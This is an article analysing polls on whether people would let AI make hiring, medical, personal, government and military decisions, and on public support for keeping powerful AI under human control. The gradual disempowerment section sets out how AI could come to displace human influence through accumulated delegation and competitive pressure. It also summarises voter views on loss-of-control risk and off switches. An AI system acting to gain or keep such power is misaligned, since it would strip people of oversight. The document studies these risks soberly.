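# Public opinion polls on letting AI make decisions for people

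## What the polls ask and why consent is at stake

Public opinion polls on delegating decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) ask people which decisions they would let an AI system make, and how much of each decision they would leave to humans. Since 2023, several organisations have asked such questions, mostly in the United States. The questions cover everyday tasks, hiring, medicine, parole and how to govern the country.

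Across the polls, Americans say they use AI more than they did but don't want it to make decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports both findings from a single survey in the summer of 2026. Of the adults surveyed, 72 percent had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in November 2024. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or whose medical procedure comes first.

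Researchers interpret this gap differently. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Chetan Jaiswal calls a similar gap, between using AI and trusting it, a contradiction. Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the Rutgers-led survey, says that using a tool and trusting it fully are different things. Her interpretation seems better, because someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter hasn't expressed a view on whether a chatbot should read that letter for the employer.

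### A scale of delegation

Delegating a decision to AI means letting an AI system do some or all of the work of making it, so delegation comes in degrees. Suppose a traveller wants to fly to Lisbon. At the first level, the AI supplies information by listing flights and prices. At the second, it recommends a flight. At the third, it acts subject to approval, filling in the booking and waiting for the traveller to confirm. At the fourth, it makes the final decision and buys the ticket without asking first. Information and recommendation are both forms of assistance, because a person still decides.

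In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) built a finer scale for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. They sort agents by the role that remains for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs all the work, and an observer can only watch. An approver has less say than the name suggests, because the agent asks for approval only in specified risky situations, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the same five levels. Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a developer's choice, separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still have to ask before every action. Even when AI improves, then, a decision moves up the scale only if someone chooses to move it.

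In the middle of the scale, a person who formally approves each AI output can become a rubber stamp, as Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) warn in *The social consequences of AI delegation*. They use "delegation" more narrowly, for cases where a person adopts an AI's output into a consequential decision with little checking or thought. On their definition, asking for background information need not count, while acting on the answer may. A recruiter with three hundred AI-ranked applications to clear before lunch still formally decides each one, but they argue that what matters is whether the recruiter has the time, information, incentive and remaining attention to contest the ranking. They concede that nobody yet knows how widespread this kind of deference is.

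Poll questions rarely cover the whole scale. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington, asked whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various areas. A "small role" in picking a jury could mean drawing up a list of names or striking people off it. The Rutgers-led survey separates assisting from making the final decision, which makes its answers easier to place on the scale. Percentages from the two surveys aren't directly comparable, even where the subject is the same.

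The scale also doesn't specify whose decision it is. The traveller hands over their own choice, but an employer who uses AI to review CVs is delegating a decision about job applicants. Each applicant is a *decision subject*, a person the decision is about, who may have had no say in whether AI makes it. Patients can be in the same position when a hospital uses AI to order its waiting list.

Moving down the scale doesn't fix this. If the AI only recommends, the recruiter makes the decision, not the applicant. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, so the employer's side holds every role in their scheme and the applicant has none.

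### Gradual disempowerment and the consent defence

Most handoffs of this kind are small, but the worry is that together they could cause gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society as AI replaces them in many small steps. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*, contrasting it with the more familiar scenario in which AI systems abruptly seize control.

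Their argument begins with why economies and governments serve people, to the extent that they do. People deliberately steer these systems by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, which gives them an incentive to keep people reasonably well off. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, rather than on its citizens' work, has little incentive to represent those citizens. When AI replaces workers and decision-makers, both kinds of influence weaken together.

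Competition pushes companies to delegate decisions to AI, even if nobody wants the end result. A company that insists on close human oversight falls behind one that cedes control to faster and cheaper AI. Companies that gain from the change can then spend money to influence politics and public opinion, which makes the change harder for voters to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues describe an end state in which humans can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. This is a forecast based on incentives, and nobody has observed that end state.

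*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar route, which it calls "accumulated delegation." It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both effective influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary handover meets that test. People delegate decisions all the time while keeping the power to change the rules.

People could hand power to AI voluntarily, unlike in a coup. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes a vicious cycle in which people willingly give AI systems more and more power.

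The consent defence rests on people's willingness to let AI make decisions for them. It holds that a collective loss of human power to AI, however large, is legitimate if individuals freely agreed to each handoff that produced it, because nobody took that power from them. Polls are relevant to this defence because they record what people say they would agree to.

### Who runs the polls

Two of the main pollsters select people at random. Pew recruits its American Trends Panel by mail from a random sample of home addresses, drawn from a Postal Service list that covers an estimated 90 to 98 percent of the population. In each household, Pew invites the adult with the next birthday. Nobody can volunteer, and nearly every adult has a chance of selection, which makes it a probability panel. For its national poll, Quinnipiac University in Connecticut dials random landline and cell phone numbers instead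 of keeping a panel, and live interviewers ask the questions.

The other three rely on volunteers. Any adult can join the panel of YouGov, a commercial polling company, and earn points worth small sums of money. According to YouGov's *Methodology*, the company chooses whom to invite to each survey so that the group resembles the population. It then weights the answers, counting some people's more heavily because the sample has too few people like them. For the UMass Lowell Center for Public Opinion's *UMass Lowell / YouGov Survey of American Adults* (2026), for instance, YouGov interviewed 1,092 people and kept the 1,000 who best matched its target population on gender, age, race and education.

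For the Rutgers-led National AI Opinion Monitor, the survey company PureSpectrum recruited 5,154 adults online, using quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveys likely voters through opt-in web panels. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it questioned 1,007 likely voters over two days in June and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks.

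AIPI also takes part in the debate that its polls cover. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, a press release from early 2026, describes the institute's work as educating policymakers and the public about the "urgent need for public oversight" of AI. The release calls the AI Policy Network its "sister advocacy organization" and quotes the Network's Mark Beall, who cites "our polling" in calling for AI legislation now. According to the institute, the Network is a separate non-profit that lobbies, and Daniel Colson founded and directs both organizations.

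None of this makes AIPI's numbers wrong. AIPI publishes the full wording of its questions, and when it commissioned YouGov to repeat some of them in 2023, the results closely matched. But the check is limited, because YouGov also surveys volunteers, and repeating a question word for word can't reveal whether its wording is slanted.

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared six online samples from 2021, some recruited at random and others made up of volunteers, with 28 benchmarks, mostly from government data, on subjects such as voting, health and work. The random panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the volunteer samples by 5.8. Pew applied its own weighting procedure to all six, so a company with a better method for weighting volunteer samples might have got more accurate results. In Pew's *Q&A* from May 2026,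 its head of methods, Courtney Kennedy, says the two kinds of poll may agree when the question is what all adults think about a topic. Volunteer samples do worse on young adults and on rare answers.

Some of the trouble comes from people who click through surveys for the reward. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) asked 11,114 volunteers four trap questions, and 18 percent failed at least one. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station. Before screening, 7 percent answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions. That share fell to 1 percent after Mercer removed everyone who had failed a trap question.

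Such people add to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement just because a pollster presents it. AIPI asks some questions in agree/disagree form, where this bias can inflate support. For others, it has respondents choose between two stated positions, so they can't simply agree. Careless answers can also make small minorities look larger, so the true share of Americans who would give AI the final say may be even lower than the Rutgers-led survey found.

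### Margin of error

A margin of error says how far a poll's result is likely to stray from the true figure merely because the pollster questioned a sample. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual 95 percent margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share giving a certain answer. The margin is widest when *p* is one half. With 1,007 people it comes to about 3.1 percentage points: if half the sample agrees with something, the true share probably lies between 47 and 53 percent.

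AIPI reports a margin of error of 4.2 points for its poll of 1,007 voters. Weighting usually widens the margin, because the result depends more on the few people whose answers count for more. A simple random sample of only about 540 people would have the same margin.

| Survey | Respondents | People surveyed | Margin for a simple random sample | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues, for Pew, June 2025 | random panel | 5,023 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
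| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | random dialling | 1,397 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| UMass Lowell Center for Public Opinion, with YouGov, March 2026 | volunteers | 1,000 | 3.1 | 4.05 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | volunteers | 1,007 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

The margins of error in the last column don't all have the same basis. When a pollster selects people at random, the margin follows from how the sample was drawn. When people volunteer, the margin holds only if the weighting model captures whatever makes them different from the population. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, therefore has a separate rule for polls of volunteers. Its *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) allows these polls to report a precision figure only with a detailed account of the model behind it and its assumptions. AIPI lists the traits it weights on but doesn't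 explain how it arrived at 4.2. YouGov acknowledges that weighting cannot correct for characteristics left out of the weights.

Random panels have a similar problem, because most people Pew selects never answer. Kennedy and colleagues report that 11 percent responded to the recruitment surveys, 73 percent of those invited to the panel agreed to join, and 34 percent of the joiners were still active by June 2025. Of the members sampled for that survey, 88 percent completed it. These rounded figures multiply to about 2.4 percent. Pew gives the cumulative response rate as 3 percent, presumably calculated from unrounded figures.

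The 1.6-point margin of error doesn't account for differences between that 3 percent and everyone else. Pew found such differences in 2021, when all three random panels it compared overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, apparently because politically engaged people are more willing to join. Pew now weights its panel on turnout, volunteering and internet use, among other things. This corrects its AI results only to the extent that those traits correlate with people's views of AI.

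## Assistance and final decisions in hiring, medicine and daily life

Americans are much more willing to let AI help with a decision than to let it make one. The gap varies with the decision, and in some personal matters most people don't want AI even to give advice.

### Hiring

The baseline for hiring is a Pew survey of 11,004 adults conducted from December 12 to 18, 2022, within three weeks of ChatGPT's release. *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that 71 percent opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision, 7 percent favoured it and 22 percent weren't sure. Fewer people opposed having AI review job applications, with 41 percent against, 28 percent in favour and 30 percent unsure.

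Opposition to AI assistance also depends on the stakes. Pew asked about employers using AI's analysis of a worker's performance to decide on a promotion or a dismissal, which counts as assistance because the employer makes the decision. Opposition was 47 percent for promotions and 55 percent for firing. The figure for firing is about midway between those for AI reviewing applications and AI making the final hiring decision.

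Some 47 percent of adults said AI would be better than humans at treating all job applicants the same way, and 15 percent said it would be worse. Since 71 percent opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision, at least 18 percent must have opposed this even though they expected AI to treat applicants more equally. Most respondents (79 percent) also called racial or ethnic bias in hiring a problem. Of these, 53 percent expected wider use of AI to reduce the bias and 13 percent expected it to make things worse. Among Black adults who saw a problem, 20 percent expected AI to worsen it.

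Applicants might want more than equal treatment, though. Forty-four percent of respondents expected AI to be worse at seeing potential in people who don't quite fit the job description, while 17 percent expected it to be better. They were about as doubtful that it could tell who would get on with their co-workers. One man in his forties said that to an AI he would be "just a series of keywords." People can consistently believe that AI would apply the same standard to everyone and that the standard would be crude.

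Rainie and colleagues also asked people whether they would want to apply for a job if the employer used AI to help choose whom to hire. Sixty-six percent said no and 32 percent said yes. The share who said no was much higher than the 41 percent who opposed AI reviewing applications. Part of the difference probably comes from the answer options, since 30 percent answered "not sure" about reviewing, while almost everyone answered yes or no about applying. But some people may also accept AI screening in general and dislike the thought of going through it themselves.

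Among those who wouldn't apply, 44 percent gave reasons to do with the human side of hiring, such as AI missing an applicant's personality. Among those who would, 28 percent mentioned fairness or objectivity, and 14 percent said the use of AI wouldn't stop them or didn't matter to them. A woman in her twenties said she would apply because she needed a job: "It's not like I have much of a choice." Her application would be weak evidence that she agreed with AI screening.

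More recent figures come from the Rutgers-led National AI Opinion Monitor, which surveyed 5,154 adults between July 5 and August 1, 2026. For each of the five decisions mentioned earlier, from jobs to medical priority, fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide. About a third (34 percent) would let AI assist in hiring but not make the final decision, and 26 percent said the same of parole. Depending on the decision, 45 to 54 percent wanted no AI involved.

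Pew's 7 percent and the Monitor's "fewer than one in ten" are not enough to show that opinion has stayed the same since 2022, because the two surveys used different methods. Pew drew its respondents from a random panel, while the Monitor used volunteers and quotas. Pew asked whether people favoured or opposed AI at each stage of hiring, and its question about the final decision didn't mention supervision. The Monitor distinguished between no AI, AI that assists and AI that makes the final decision unsupervised. Any of these differences could produce or hide a change of several points. They would be less likely to hide a large swing towards letting AI decide, and there's no sign of one.

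A survey that repeats the same questions is a better guide to change. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) compares answers from 2023 and 2026 on whether AI does various tasks better or worse than people. The share saying "worse" fell by 7 percentage points for driving a car, 6 for financial advice and 5 for medical advice, but hardly changed for hiring recommendations. Gallup didn't ask whether AI should be allowed to make these decisions, but at least on hiring, people's opinion of AI's performance hasn't improved in a way that would make them more willing to let it decide.

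### Medicine

Pew's December 2022 survey also asked Americans how they would feel if their own health care provider relied on AI to do things like diagnose disease and recommend treatments. Sixty percent said they would be uncomfortable, and 39 percent said they would be comfortable (Tyson, Pasquini and colleagues, 2023, *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI*). Responses differed widely between particular uses.

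| Use in the respondent's own care | What AI would do | Would want it (%) | Would not want it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | scan images of the skin and flag areas for testing | 65 | 33 |
| Surgery | control a robot that performs the operation or parts of it | 40 | 59 |
| Pain treatment after surgery | help decide the amount of medication | 31 | 67 |
| Mental health support | hold conversations with the patient as a chatbot | 20 | 79 |

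The scale from assistance to final decision explains only part of this ranking. Skin cancer screening comes first, as expected, because AI only points to areas that need a test. But more people wanted the robot surgeon than wanted AI's help with the dose of a painkiller, even though Tyson and colleagues describe surgical robots under development that could complete procedures with full autonomy.

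Expected benefit seems to matter as well. Fifty-five percent thought AI would make skin cancer diagnoses more accurate, while only 26 percent thought it would improve pain treatment. Contact with another person also seems to matter. More people expected AI to reduce medical mistakes than to increase them (40 percent to 27 percent), but 57 percent expected it to harm patients' relationships with their providers and only 13 percent expected it to improve them. The mental health chatbot may have come last because talking to someone is a large part of therapy.

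Views on the chatbot may have softened since, but later polls asked different questions and can't show whether they did. When Kennedy and colleagues asked in June 2025 what role AI should play in providing mental health support, 46 percent said at least a small one and 36 percent said none. Someone could accept a small role for AI in other people's care without wanting a chatbot for themselves. Pew Research Center (2026) found that one in ten adults used chatbots for emotional support. That figure covers adults in general, so it isn't comparable with the 20 percent from Pew's 2022 question, which asked people to suppose they were already seeking help.

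Reluctance to let AI decide seems to involve more than doubt about its accuracy. In a poll conducted between March 19 and 23, 2026, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults whose information they would prefer to rely on if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Eighty-one percent chose a combination of AI and a human, 14 percent chose a human alone and 3 percent chose AI alone.

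The 14 percent who chose the human alone, nearly five times as many as chose AI alone, are the clearest evidence against the accuracy explanation. Respondents were asked to assume that the human reads scans less accurately, so anyone who cared only about accuracy had no reason to rely on the human alone. Those who did either wanted something other than accuracy or didn't believe the assumption. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, attributes the preference for a human second opinion to a lack of trust in AI, which fits both explanations.

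The 81 percent are harder to interpret, because wanting both readers can be the accurate choice. Suppose the AI misses 10 tumours in every 100 and the radiologist misses 20. If their mistakes are independent and the patient gets a follow-up test whenever either of them sees something, the share of tumours that both miss is

$$0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.02$$

or 2 in every 100. In practice both would tend to miss the same faint tumours, so the gain would be smaller, and two readers would also raise more false alarms. Still, a patient who cared about nothing except finding the tumour could sensibly ask for both.

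A human can also make the result worse, for instance by overruling the AI when the AI is right. Quinnipiac didn't say how AI alone compares with AI and a human together, so we can't tell from its result whether people would still want a human involved if that led to more errors. A question that stipulated this would separate the two motives. Quinnipiac also didn't ask who should prevail if the AI and the radiologist disagree. The poll does show that outperforming a human isn't enough, by itself, to make people want AI to work alone.

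### Daily life and work

People are more relaxed about letting AI help in everyday life, where the decisions are usually their own. Kennedy and colleagues asked 5,023 adults between June 9 and 15, 2025 how much they would be willing to let AI assist them with day-to-day tasks and activities. Thirteen percent said a lot, 60 percent a little and 27 percent not at all. About four-fifths of the 73 percent who were willing chose "a little." The question didn't specify the kind of assistance, so someone who wants a shopping list and someone who wants a daily planner could both give that answer.

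Many people want AI to have no part at all in some personal matters. In the same survey, 73 percent wanted it to have no role in advising people on their faith, and 66 percent wanted it to have none in judging whether two people could fall in love. Neither role involves making a final decision, so keeping a person in charge wouldn't settle these respondents' objection.

Two YouGov polls found that Americans trust AI less when it goes beyond providing information or recommendations. In the first, of 1,287 adults on December 4, 2025, 31 percent trusted AI to provide information or make recommendations and 41 percent didn't. Four days later, YouGov asked another 1,187 adults about AI systems that make decisions or take actions, and 18 percent trusted them while 53 percent didn't.

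YouGov also asked which tasks people would never trust AI with, and 68 percent picked acting on their behalf without their reviewing each action. In the example of the traveller flying to Lisbon, those people would at most let AI fill in the booking and wait for approval. But the wording is broad enough to cover both reordering milk and selling a house, and a respondent who was thinking of the house might not mind AI reordering the milk. The other 32 percent didn't necessarily agree to let AI act without review, because they only left one item on a list unselected.

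People are laxer in practice than in what they say they'd allow. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a poll it ran with the research company Morning Consult between May 27 and 30, 2026. In the past week, more than a quarter of the adults had acted on an AI answer without checking it. They took the action themselves rather than letting AI act alone, but this comes close to what Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno mean by delegation, where a person adopts an AI's output with little thought.

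At work, someone else often makes the decisions. In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked people whether they would take a job in which an AI program supervised them directly, setting their schedules and handing out their tasks. Eighty percent were unwilling and 15 percent were willing. Such a supervisor would make decisions about the same person every working day, and the question included no human manager who could overrule it. But refusing in a poll has no consequences, and someone with rent due and no other offer might take the job anyway, for the same reason that the woman in Pew's survey would send in her application.

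People don't object to every use of AI by employers. In Pew's 2022 survey, Rainie and colleagues found that 43 percent favoured and 34 percent opposed using AI to monitor how workers drive on company trips. At the other extreme, 70 percent opposed and 9 percent favoured using face recognition to analyse employees' facial expressions. Both are surveillance, but employers have an obvious reason to monitor driving, because bad driving can kill someone.

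### Age, familiarity and country

Younger adults are more willing than older ones to let AI help. In the June 2025 survey by Kennedy and colleagues, 23 percent of those under 30 wouldn't let AI assist with daily tasks at all, compared with 36 percent of those aged 65 and over. But YouGov found that even among Generation Z, more people distrusted AI to make decisions or take actions (43 percent) than trusted it (26 percent).

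The newest polls make it doubtful that reluctance will fade as these younger adults replace their elders. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) report that 55 percent of adults under 30 are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 47 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2024. Among all 3,488 adults in this Pew survey of June 22 to 28, 2026, the figure was 52 percent, so young adults are no longer less worried about AI than adults overall. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 percent in a year. Neither question is about delegating decisions to AI, and a person can worry about AI taking jobs while letting it book a flight.

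In the 2022 results, people who had heard more about AI were more accepting of it. Among those who had heard a lot about AI in hiring, 43 percent favoured its use in reviewing applications, against 21 percent of those who had heard nothing. Tyson and colleagues found that 50 percent of people who had heard a lot about AI were comfortable with its use in their own medical care, against 28 percent of those who had heard nothing. This could mean that people warm to AI as they learn about it, or that people who already like it read more about it. If the first explanation were right, attitudes should improve as familiarity spreads, but recently they haven't. The share of Americans who told Gallup they were somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 70 percent in 2026, but the share who think it does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 percent in the last year.

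British answers resemble American ones. In YouGov's December 2025 polls in Britain, 72 percent wouldn't trust AI to act on their behalf without approving each action beforehand, and 60 percent distrusted it to make decisions or take actions. YouGov's summary puts the share who trusted it at 18 percent, but its breakdown adds up to 14 percent, with 1 percent trusting AI a lot and 13 percent somewhat. YouGov also lists the same two sample sizes for Britain as for the United States, so one pair may be a copying error. Given these discrepancies, small differences between the two countries mean little.

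Americans may be unusually wary of AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries in Pew's comparison. Pew compared how people feel about AI in daily life, which doesn't show whether people in those countries would also let AI make more of their decisions.

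## Who should control AI, according to the polls

People's own use of AI can differ from the rules they want for everyone. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 adult citizens in early April, covered both in medicine. Thirty percent had used AI for health advice, and another 22 percent would consider it. But only 27 percent would allow publicly available AI tools to provide medical information, even if the tools gave no definitive diagnosis or treatment plan, and 54 percent wouldn't.

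Fifty-two percent of respondents had used AI for health advice or would consider it, and 54 percent would forbid it to give medical information. These figures add up to 106 percent, so, taken at face value, they mean that at least 6 percent of respondents belong to both groups. The overlap is probably larger, because it would be 6 percent only if everyone outside the first group favoured the ban. However, some respondents may have counted tips on stretching a sore back as health advice but not as medical information.

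People who trust their own judgement more than other people's could reasonably use AI for medical questions and still want a ban. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash knows how far they rely on the answer, and they can still see a doctor. But a rule also has to cover a stranger who stops taking heart medication because a chatbot suggested it.

### What AI tools may do for anyone

YouGov had put the same question about permitted uses to 1,133 adult citizens in January, in *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026).

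| What publicly available AI tools would do | Would allow, January (%) | Would not allow, January (%) | Would not allow, April (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer advice on investments and finance | 40 | 35 | 34 |
| Give personalised legal advice | 27 | 49 | 45 |
| Provide medical information without a definitive diagnosis or treatment plan | 27 | 54 | 54 |
| Provide definitive diagnoses or treatment plans | 18 | 62 | 59 |
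| Recommend how people should vote | 11 | 73 | 73 |

Opposition to these uses hardly changed in three months. The largest change, 4 points on legal advice, could be due to chance, because YouGov's margin of error was 3.9 points for each full sample and each respondent in April saw only ten of the fifteen uses.

In January, opposition to AI giving definitive diagnoses was only 8 points higher than opposition to AI giving medical information. In hiring, the gap between AI reviewing applications and AI making the final decision was 30 points. The wording may have narrowed the medical gap, because the item about information also contained the words "definitive medical diagnoses," and a hurried respondent could miss the word "without." YouGov's list also included hate speech, instructions for making weapons and sexual images of children, which may have made respondents more inclined to forbid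 other uses. Respondents still distinguished between uses, since more of them would allow investment advice than would forbid it.

People's use of AI in voting fits the rule they want. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September probability-panel survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Ten percent had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for in the midterm elections, close to the 11 percent who told YouGov in January that they would allow AI to recommend votes. Twenty-one percent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot.

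### Government and the military

People can choose whether to ask a chatbot for medical advice, but when a government delegates decisions to AI, everyone who lives under that government is subject to those decisions and can't opt out.

In Pew's June 2025 survey, Kennedy and colleagues found that 60 percent of respondents wanted AI to have no role in deciding how to govern the country. Twenty-seven percent accepted some role, and only 4 percent wanted a big one. For selecting juries, 47 percent wanted no role and 33 percent accepted one. But 61 percent accepted at least a small role for AI in identifying criminal suspects, and 70 percent did for searching for fraud in government benefits claims.

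A false accusation of fraud can cost a family its income, so low stakes can't explain why so many people accept AI in fraud detection. The wording of the questions may matter more. Pew asked about *searching* for fraud and *identifying* suspects, which suggests that an official will look at what the AI finds, whereas the question on governing was about *making decisions*. Respondents may have been distinguishing between assistance and final decisions, as they do with hiring, although Pew didn't specify who would cut off a claimant's benefits after the AI flagged the claim.

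YouGov got a similar result in December 2025, when 63 percent of adults picked political decisions as something they would never trust AI with.

Opinion is more divided on military uses. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 51 percent opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36 percent supported it. Republicans supported it by 56 percent to 27, while Democrats opposed it by 72 percent to 20. Adults overall split almost evenly on AI surveillance for security purposes, with 45 percent in favour and 44 percent against.

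Young adults are the most willing to let AI help with everyday tasks, but Generation Z opposed AI target selection by 69 percent to 24, while the oldest generation supported it by 47 percent to 32. These answers probably reflect people's views of the military and the president who commands it as well as their views of AI. The wording also doesn't specify how much the AI would decide, because "select" could mean suggesting targets to an officer or choosing them alone.

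### Control of powerful AI

Pollsters have also asked whether people should keep control of AI systems far more capable than today's, and what the law should require of the companies that build them. AIPI, which favours a cautious approach to AI, commissioned its first YouGov poll on such questions in July 2023. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll*, 72 percent of the 1,001 people polled preferred to slow AI development and 8 percent to speed it up. Eighty-two percent didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI.

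In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters whether they agreed with three statements about control:

- There should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems (86 percent agreed).
- There is a serious risk of losing control of AI as it becomes more powerful, and Congress should ensure that this risk is addressed (84 percent).
- Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it (82 percent).

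No more than 8 percent disagreed with any of them. AIPI also asked respondents to choose between pairs of positions, with "not sure" as a third answer. Respondents preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and to a temporary ban on more powerful AI by 66 percent to 21. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17.

### How much the wording matters

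Given the full question wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the three control statements look like the weaker evidence. They mention no drawbacks or counterarguments, which invites acquiescence bias. The statement about Congress also combines two claims, so a voter who thinks the risk is serious but doesn't want Congress to handle it has no accurate answer.

AIPI acknowledges that it didn't specify how the off switch would work. Its report describes three kinds of control: restricting access to the chips that AI runs on, withdrawing or limiting a model already in use, and cutting off a data centre's power or network. Different people could control the switch depending on which kind is used. A voter who wants the developer to control it would agree with the statement, as would one who wants the president to.

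Other questions in the same survey suggest how much the format might matter. Eight of them gave arguments from supporters and critics before asking whether voters supported a policy. Support ranged from 55 percent, for shared safety standards with other countries, to 71 percent, for mandatory testing before release. The average was about 65 percent, compared with 84 percent for the three control statements. Not all of that gap is acquiescence bias, because the questions cover different proposals and some, such as export controls, have obvious drawbacks. But support for an off switch might be lower than 86 percent if voters first heard a good argument against one.

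Forced choices are better evidence, but the question behind the 78-to-8 result was worded in favor of regulation. AIPI's report says its central questions present regulation "with the counterargument attached," but this one included no counterargument. It described the standards as preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control. It described no regulation as putting all responsibility for illegal activity on users, and mentioned no advantage of that option, such as faster innovation.

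Other questions presented the lighter option more fairly. AIPI told voters that some people think companies understand the technology best and should lead on safety standards, while others want a stronger role for government because of the risks to the public. Voters preferred government-led standards by 62 percent to 24. After a similar introduction, voters preferred a formal safety review to light-touch oversight by 68 percent to 20.

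The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) argues that majority support for oversight holds across different versions of the question. It counts eight versions, five that forced a choice and three that asked about a single proposal. Support ranged from 59 to 78 percent, and oversight led by at least five to two in every version. AIPI concedes that the size of the majority depends on the question. That seems right, so the existence of a majority is much better established than any particular percentage.

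Support for halting AI development depends heavily on the alternatives a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll gave respondents four views on what AI companies should do. Thirty percent said companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent said they should slow down.

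| Poll | What respondents could choose | For halting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | agree or disagree: no smarter-than-human AI until companies demonstrate control | 82 |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | support for an immediate pause until proven safe | just under 67 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | temporary ban or no regulation | 63 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | four options on the pace of development | 30 |
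| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21 |

The top and bottom rows come from the same survey. If 82 percent agreed with the statement and 66 percent preferred standards to a ban, then at least 48 percent did both, because

$$82 + 66 - 100 = 48$$

These voters weren't necessarily contradicting themselves, because the statement covered only AI smarter than humans, while the ban covered anything more powerful than today's systems. They may also have expected mandatory standards to keep AI under control. But the 82 percent can't all count as supporters of a moratorium. A CBS News poll from September, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

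### Polls by organisations without a position on AI

AP-NORC's September survey has the closest counterpart to AIPI's control statements. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Only about half rated technological innovation that highly on the same scale, and slightly fewer gave competing with China such a high rating. Because respondents didn't rate every priority highly, this is better evidence than AIPI's 84 percent for much the same conclusion.

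Working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. This is almost the same as AIPI's 78 to 8, and Gallup's question described a drawback on each side. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development," and 9 percent opposed them.

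Competition with China could weaken support for limits on AI, because people may fear a rival's AI more than their own country's. When America's New Majority Project asked voters to consider China becoming the world leader in AI, the share who wanted the fastest possible development rose by 14 points to 33 percent, but half still preferred limits. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research, in which a majority supported stricter regulation even if the United States lost its lead as a result.

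AIPI calls partisan differences "negligible," and on its three control statements they were at most 5 points. They were larger on a question about the government's record. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a probability panel of 1,320 adults, found that 68 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22 percent thought it had done about the right amount, and 8 percent thought it had done too much. Eighty percent of Democrats said "too little," compared with 58 percent of Republicans. Some respondents may have been rating the president, who was a Republican.

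### Who should hold the control

In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. An off switch would help little against the first danger if the wrong people controlled it, so wanting AI under human control still leaves open which humans should have that control.

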